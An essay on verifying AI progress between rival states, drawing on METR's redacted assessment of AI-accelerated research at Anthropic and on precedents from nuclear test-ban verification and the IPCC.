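METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers reported "signs of life".

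Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A foreign government would want this evidence, because satellites and chip counts don't reveal algorithmic progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

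The assessment still corrected the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

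Anthropic's own position changed in the same week. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, and she concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced this, or the company may have been about to say so anyway.

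### If the assessor answered to a rival

Beijing would have little reason to treat METR as neutral. METR belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. One member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Sceptics in Beijing could suspect that the twofold figure was too high, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors reward fast progress, or too low, because the company also wanted to reassure people about safety.

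Such doubts make a reassuring report much less useful. In the earlier example of a government monitoring its rival, a clean report lowered the estimated chance of a hidden breakthrough from 10% to 4.5%. If Beijing thought there was a 50% chance that an American assessor would keep quiet about a breakthrough it had found, the same report would lower the estimate only to 7.6%.

Adding Chinese members to METR's team would make its reports more believable in Beijing, but Anthropic would find the team much harder to accept. The company withheld evidence from the public to avoid helping competitors, so it is very unlikely to show it to people who answer to a rival state. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must be independent of the company they assess. A joint body would also have to be independent of two governments.

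Redactions would be easier to accept if both sides knew in advance what they could cover. In October, Anthropic announced such limits for six METR researchers. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in preset categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a better model for a treaty than the right to remove anything non-public. But one of the categories is information about model architectures, so a treaty with the same categories could let one side conceal a breakthrough that was a new architecture.

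The assessors would also need to be free to ask questions they hadn't planned. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for an earlier report, METR had to justify its questions to companies in advance and received answers that lawyers and press officers had checked. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. Cotra would prefer companies to open all their research to one another and the public, but she admits that this would destroy very valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead.

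It might be more realistic for an American team to assess American laboratories and a Chinese team to assess Chinese ones, using the same tests and reporting form. Each side could write half the questions for the other's models and send an observer, who would watch the tests but not see any training code. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it, so the two sides would have to leave out some of the most informative questions. The observers could make it harder to fake a score, but they could not be sure that the laboratory had submitted its best model.

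### Whether joint findings change governments' minds

The most encouraging precedent comes from a dispute over nuclear testing in the 1980s. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Much of the dispute was about how to calculate the size of an explosion from the size of the tremor on a seismograph. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, so a formula that worked in Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

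In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. Two years later, their governments agreed on new verification rules and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force. Relations were already improving, so the experiment was only part of the reason, but it gave both sides data on the same explosions to discuss. American and Chinese testers could begin in the same way, by separately scoring the same open-weight model and finding out why their results differed.

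Climate science is a less encouraging example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown later. Yet in 2018 four major oil producers, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming that the UN's own climate conference had requested. Similarly, in March 2003 UN inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded that month.

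Governments seem most willing to accept a joint finding when they already want the dispute settled and would lose little by accepting the answer. Washington might accept an estimate that the AI gap is a few months smaller than it had hoped, but it probably would not accept a finding that an American company should stop a training run.

### Too slow for a sudden leap

A serious objection to consensus reports is that they take too long and leave out whatever their authors can't agree on. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded the possibility that ice would flow into the sea faster, because the science was too uncertain. In 2013 the IPCC included part of that effect, and its range for high emissions was 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100. The 2007 report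 mentioned the omission, but many readers remember only the range.

An AI panel would face the same temptation with sudden progress, which is hard to predict from published evidence. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* describes a dilemma in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may have no time left to act on it.

Publishing the spread of expert opinion would help. Suppose 30 of 40 experts put the chance of a major leap within a year at 5%, and the other ten put it at 40%. The average is about 14%, so a consensus text might describe the leap as "unlikely". But a government ought to know that a quarter of the experts are seriously worried, and why. METR set a useful example of open disagreement when it published its view that the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report was not adequately supported by the report itself.

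The two countries could also separate measurement from interpretation by having their teams exchange test scores every month and write the long report once a year. They could agree to meet within a week if any model scored, say, ten points above the trend. METR published its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, so a small team can work quickly once it has access.

A fast joint warning would reach both governments at once, so neither would have to guess what the other knew, but it might not calm them. If the scores showed that an American laboratory had moved far ahead, Beijing would have better evidence for its worst case than its own spies could have provided, and the week before the meeting would be dangerous.
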